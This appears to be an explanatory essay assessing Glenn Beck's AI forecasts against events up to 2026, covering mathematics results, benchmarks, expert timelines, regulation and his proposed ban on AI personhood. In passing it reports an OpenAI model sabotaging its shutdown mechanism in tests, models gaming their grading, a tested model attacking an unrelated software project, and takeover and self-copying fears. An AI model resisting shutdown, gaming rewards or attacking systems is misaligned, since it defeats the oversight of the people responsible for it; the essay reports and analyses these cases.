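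In mathematics, the evidence points the other way. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. A century of progress in a decade would be ten times the usual rate, and on this count the rate was more than sixty times as high. One of the problems resolved was a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to it in September. However, famous problems are only part of mathematics, and a proof can be checked at once, whereas a technology such as a new drug has to go through years of trials.

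AI is also improving faster. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The index can show acceleration, but it can't settle Beck's claim because nobody can convert its points into years of ordinary progress.

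METR, an independent tester of AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is an early, mild form of the feedback that Beck described in *Cowards*. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

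The phrase "well-specified" matters. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on the index. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the findings that mattered. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. To replace an employee, a firm needs the whole job done to standard, which helps explain how AI can transform mathematics in the same year that unemployment stands at 4 percent.

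### Superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence has not arrived, and Epoch AI's test suggests that artificial general intelligence, strictly defined, has not either. Readers of *Addicted to Outrage* recall a warning about superintelligence but no date for it. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, 2029, is three years away.

Well-informed people disagree widely about what comes next. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His fear is more specific than the one in Barrat's Busy Child story, and researchers can already observe the behaviour on a small scale. In July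 2026, for example, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real, unrelated software project, though the institute says no harm resulted.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047.

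These forecasts can both be reasonable because they concern different questions. A machine could do terrible damage while remaining worse than a good lawyer at law, and Christiano spoke of a high risk, which is a weaker claim than a prediction. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and nearly all of the year's results in mathematics, and some members might give earlier dates now. But Christiano is one person, and the survey reports the middle of a wide range of opinion. Beck's warning about superintelligence therefore remains undecided, though it is easier to defend than in 2018, when most people who heard it would have dismissed it as science fiction.

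### Surveillance, basic income and the law

Beck's readers remember his warnings about Chinese surveillance only in general terms, so there is no dated claim to check. In 2018 the usual example was China's social credit system, which is mostly a collection of official records and blacklists. Much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. Many Americans imagined a computer giving every citizen a score, but Vincent Brussee explains in *China's Social Credit Score* (2022), written for the Berlin institute MERICS, that no such national score exists. People who ignore a court judgment can be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Several cities tried out scores for residents, generally with small rewards.

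China's surveillance in Xinjiang, where it detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, was more frightening than its social credit score. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that it flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. People had good reason to fear that a government would use new technology to keep control, even if the score was largely a myth.

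American researchers now have much better evidence on basic income than Beck could have had. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment reduced work slightly, as those who received it were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked a little over an hour less each week. A trial like this cannot show what would happen under the conditions Beck had in mind, where everybody receives the payment and there are few jobs to go back to. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues for a different priority. Irwin and Brown report that he wants the government to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

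Beck expected a divided country to handle these changes badly, but Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Republicans, whose party was in power, were more likely to trust the government to regulate it. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites Quinnipiac University polling in which the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent about a year later.

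State legislatures have done most of the lawmaking on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require annual independent audits from 2028. Congress has three major proposals before it, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but has passed none of them. The three state laws meet some of the demand for control that readers found in Beck's book, but they don't help young programmers who can't get a first job.

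## How Beck's advice changed after 2018

Beck returned to AI in print with *Dark Future*, which he wrote with Justin Haskins and published on 11 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT was released. In an excerpt that Blaze Media ran as *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Disruption*, he distinguishes narrow AI from AGI and ASI, as a reader remembered him doing in *Addicted to Outrage*. He writes that AGI and ASI "do not exist" and that he is glad, because the world isn't ready for them.

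The excerpt is calmer about jobs than the 2018 book, and better sourced. Beck gives no unemployment rate, but writes that narrow AI is beginning to push many workers out and will do so much faster over the next decade. Instead of "according to some", he now names Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who argued in *Futureproof* that office workers may be more at risk than manual workers. Roose cites a 2018 contest to find legal problems in five nondisclosure agreements, in which twenty corporate lawyers averaged 85 percent accuracy and a program from the start-up LawGeex scored 94 percent. Checking a standard contract is a small part of a lawyer's work, but Roose's emphasis on offices has held up better than the robot figures Beck read out in 2017.

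After three bland paragraphs about ChatGPT, Beck also reveals that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of them when he asked for text "in the style of Glenn Beck". He says they were good enough to fool his editors, though they used the word "folks" more often than he does.

The larger change was in whom Beck blamed. *Cowards* accuses officials and established businesses of trying to hold technology back, while *Dark Future* says powerful people want the technology and plan to use it to control everybody else. Explaining the theory to Carol Roth in *The next phase of the Great Reset may bring a 'Dark Future'*, Haskins said that the World Economic Forum, which gathers business and political leaders at Davos, wants companies to build environmental and social scoring into AI, digital currencies and virtual reality. He argued that conservatives should stop defending large corporations in the name of the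 free market because corporations and government had become inseparable. This was a shift from 2017, when Beck had praised capitalism on air.

Haskins weakened the theory himself when Roth asked about motives. He said some of these people want money, some want power, some think they are saving the West from China, and some executives are afraid of their shareholders. People with such different motives could produce biased software without any plan from Davos, and the Forum cannot order a company to build anything. Beck and Haskins have a stronger case for their simpler worry that whoever trains an AI system can shape what millions of people read. Haskins was more careful about jobs than Beck had been in 2018. He told Roth that new technologies could displace, "but not necessarily eliminate", hundreds of millions of jobs worldwide over a couple of decades.

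Beck was gloomier on air. In April 2023 he warned that it might be too late to turn AI off, according to Blaze Media's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (2023). He said that algorithms would fight wars in seconds, and that a machine told to protect the planet might decide to kill all the people on it. He still opposed regulation, as he had in 2013, because it would give the government more power. He told listeners to stop worshipping technology, spend more time with people and practise self-control. This advice is close to his cure for outrage and has the same limit, since spending less time online may help a listener but does nothing to stop algorithms from fighting wars.

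### "AI is a shovel"

Two years later Beck gave nearly the opposite advice. His essay *The most important warning of your lifetime* probably dates from early March 2025, since the posts around it on his website discuss Donald Trump's quarrel with Volodymyr Zelensky on 28 February. The website prints it below the 2017 transcript of *Technology Rescues People From Poverty*. Beck told readers to open Grok 3 or ChatGPT "this weekend" and push it to its limits. A chief executive could have it analyse competitors, an artist could ask it for criticism, and a parent at home could use it to plan the budget. Anticipating the objection that he had spent years calling AI dangerous, he answered that anyone who did not master the tool would be at its mercy.

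Beck still warned against depending on AI. He wrote that it is "a shovel—an extremely powerful shovel, but still just a tool", not a friend or a partner. A few paragraphs earlier he had written, "We've passed the point where AI is just a tool." These statements contradict each other if they describe the same machine. The essay makes more sense if the shovel is the chatbot of 2025 and the master is the superintelligence he expected to follow, but Beck doesn't make that distinction.

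He also still advised people to adapt, as he had in *Cowards*. Workers would need to retrain every three to five years, he wrote, which comes to nine to fifteen times in a 45-year career. He now thought doctors, lawyers and engineers would lose their jobs too, as Harari had told him in 2017.

Beck wrote that "the next 18 months will change everything" and that people who had not learned to use AI by then would never catch up. That period ended around September 2026. AI did transform some fields in that time, mathematics above all, but most Americans still had jobs, and people who first opened a chatbot that September could still learn to use it. The tools have generally become easier to use, which helps latecomers. Skill with AI also doesn't protect everyone, since the evidence of lost job openings is strongest for young programmers, who are familiar with it.

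In the same essay, Beck said he had been "ringing this bell" for 30 years, or since about 1995. He repeated the claim in *Stargate's dark truth*, an essay on the Stargate data-centre project. His earliest warning on record is his Kurzweil interview of May 2008, 17 years before. His interest is older, and Blaze Media quotes him in an undated segment as having been "reading about this since the '90s". He may have talked about thinking machines as a music-radio host in 1995, but his documented warnings cover about half of the 30 years he claims.

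### The countdowns of 2025

Beck set several more deadlines that year. In a broadcast from around the end of May, transcribed as The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, he cited tests in which an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged the mechanism meant to switch it off. He said machines that improve themselves were "six months to a year away, maximum". That deadline has passed, and AI now speeds up the work of the people who build it. This is a step towards what Beck described, but he predicted that machines would improve themselves "not by our hand", and human researchers are still involved.

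In July, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4. Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) quotes Beck as saying, "This is the last year that we have before things get really weird." The article is also among the documents of a House of Representatives hearing held four days later, which shows that it reached Congress but not that it was right. Beck said Grok 4 scored "100% on any test for any field", but the same article gives its score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure progress towards AGI, as 16.2 percent. Beck did not say what would count as weird, so nobody can check his deadline.

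By December, Beck had begun a second 18-month period, ending around June 2027, although the first had nine months left. He also made a larger claim about progress. In 2018 he expected a century of progress in a decade, but in a conversation with the talk-show host Dave Rubin, which Blaze Media reports without a date, he expected the next ten years to bring as much progress as the years from 1770 to 2020.

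Beck made his best short-range forecast, a modest one, in the Stargate essay. He wrote that by 2026 people would hear less about "AI" and more about "agents", programs that carry out whole tasks for their users. Agents are now routine in software work. He expected them to run people's calendars, travel and households too, and thought the poor would be especially tempted by a free personal assistant that also watched them.

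### From no regulation to a ban

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Beck signed it, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names him among the first signatories. Harari also signed, which Beck found "mind-boggling".

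Within hours Beck interviewed Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, on his programme. In the interview, transcribed as *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck asked him how anyone could stop superintelligence when China was rushing towards it too.

Tegmark replied that there are two races. In one, the United States and China compete for economic and military power with tools they can control. In the other, each tries to be first to build a machine that nobody can control. He called this second race a "suicide race" because the winner loses power as well. The Chinese Communist Party likes control, he argued, so it has its own reasons to stop such a machine. He compared this to the Cold War, when the two sides did not need to trust each other. Neither launched its missiles because each knew that doing so was suicide and that the other knew it too.

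The argument depends on both governments believing they would lose control of a superintelligence. A government that thought it could keep control would have a reason to race. The Cold War comparison is also less comforting than Tegmark made it sound, since the two sides avoided war but still built tens of thousands of warheads. A secret training run may also be harder to detect than a missile launch.

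Tegmark's evidence from medicine was muddled, but it supports his argument. When Tegmark said the world had stigmatised human cloning, Beck mentioned a scientist in China, and Tegmark replied that the Chinese government had jailed him. They presumably meant He Jiankui, who edited the genes of embryos but did not clone anyone. Tegmark also said that a drug disaster that led to safety rules had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. He probably meant thalidomide, which harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. It harmed very few in the United States because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it, which is a better argument for a regulator than the story Tegmark told.

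Beck answered "Right" when Tegmark defended the drug regulator. He had said for twelve years that government could not be the answer, but now he was asking listeners to sign a call for a ban that only governments could enforce. He did not explain the change. His advice is consistent if he means that people should use today's AI but nobody should build ASI. He came close to saying so at the end of the interview, when he told listeners that AI is nothing to fear if they remain its master.

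### Who should hold the power

Beck still distrusted government. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the Future of Life Institute's Ben Cumming, who was delighted that Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Both had endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Six weeks later they disagreed over Sanders's proposal that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, with voting shares and board seats, and hold it in a fund for the public. According to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026), Beck agreed that the companies had built their systems "on your back", but he begged listeners not to let the government "get deeper in bed" with firms that, he said, were learning to manipulate people's minds.

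A ban raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to enforce it and Beck has not named anyone he would trust to do so. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which is roughly what the Statement asks for. In *Bern notice*, Haskins (2026) attacked the bill for putting the federal government in charge, with a Cabinet-level regulator and prison terms of up to 20 years. Haskins was writing for himself, and Beck may disagree.

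He had meanwhile become more pessimistic than the Statement, which would allow superintelligence once scientists know how to control it. In May 2026, he told his fellow host Allie Beth Stuckey in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026) that nobody would ever know how, because "everything we would do is a baby gate". If he is right, the ban should be permanent.

A month later he was telling young people not to despair. "The weight is real, but the despair is a sales pitch," he said in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck to young Americans* (2026). He told them that AI has all the answers but no reason to get out of bed. The advice was kind, but the previous December his own company had used the words "18 months to dystopia" to promote one of his segments.

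Beck is hostile to basic income but sounds resigned to it. In one undated segment he says that when the jobs are gone, "you're going to have to have Universal Basic Income". In another, Blaze Media presents it as one of the dystopian ideas he wants people to be ready to reject. In that segment he expects machines to replace factory workers first, then truck drivers, then coders, though so far they have replaced coders before truck drivers.

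His most practical advice came in August 2026, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was now "in the singularity". Beck took the word from black holes and said it meant "you're past the point of return", according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck's URGENT warning* (2026). He had already said in the shovel essay, 17 months earlier, that humanity had crossed that point. He wanted America to make sure that China did not control the outcome, although Tegmark had tried to talk him out of such a race if its goal was superintelligence. He also wanted towns to bargain "like hell" with companies that propose data centres. He said a town could refuse outright, or demand that property tax end and that the company pay 20 percent of everybody's electricity bill.

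Like Sanders's fund, this would give ordinary people a share of the money from AI, but a town would negotiate the terms and the federal government would own nothing. It is as specific as the immigration plan in *Addicted to Outrage*. Its weakness is that a company can go to the next town, so bargaining hard works best where the site has something rare, such as spare power, or where neighbouring towns hold out together.

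### The ban on AI personhood

Beck's most detailed proposal is a constitutional amendment called the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood", which Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) prints in full. It stems from the same worry as his example of a self-driving car that might want a vote. Beck expects AI companies to campaign for civil rights for their systems, "because if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down". He thinks an AI with civil rights could also vote.

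The amendment has four clauses:

1. No AI system, "regardless of its capabilities or autonomy", is a person under the Constitution or under federal or state law.
2. No such system may have civil rights or constitutional protections, sue or be sued, or enjoy the privileges of human beings or of legal persons such as corporations.
3. Congress and the states may both pass laws to enforce the ban.
4. People may go on using AI in business, science, education and defence, provided this gives it no rights.

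Some states had already passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade its government bodies to recognise AI as a person in 2024. Idaho's law also covers animals and "environmental elements", partly in response to campaigns for the rights of rivers. Federal appeals courts have also ruled that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work. Existing law is therefore mostly consistent with Beck's position. A constitutional amendment would bind every state and future legislatures, but it needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states.

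Beck has a better argument for it than the one about voting machines. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering whether to give the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because manufacturers could use that status to escape blame. Beck's second clause would prevent this, because an injured person could sue only the people and companies behind the machine.

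A moral objection to the words "regardless of its capabilities" is that the Constitution would forbid giving an AI system rights even if evidence showed that it could suffer. The harm would be smaller than it first appears, because Congress could protect machines from cruelty without making them persons, as the law already does for dogs.

The amendment also would not stop an AI system that can copy itself and resist its operators, like the one in Barrat's story, because such a system could keep running regardless of the law. Beck's fear about shutdown applies to a weaker system, which people could switch off unless a judge forbade it.

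The amendment's largest gap is corporations, because it leaves them their legal rights and does not require a human to run them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law may let software control a limited liability company with no human members. The amendment would stop the self-driving car in Beck's 2018 book from owning its fares, but a company that the car controlled might still be able to own them.
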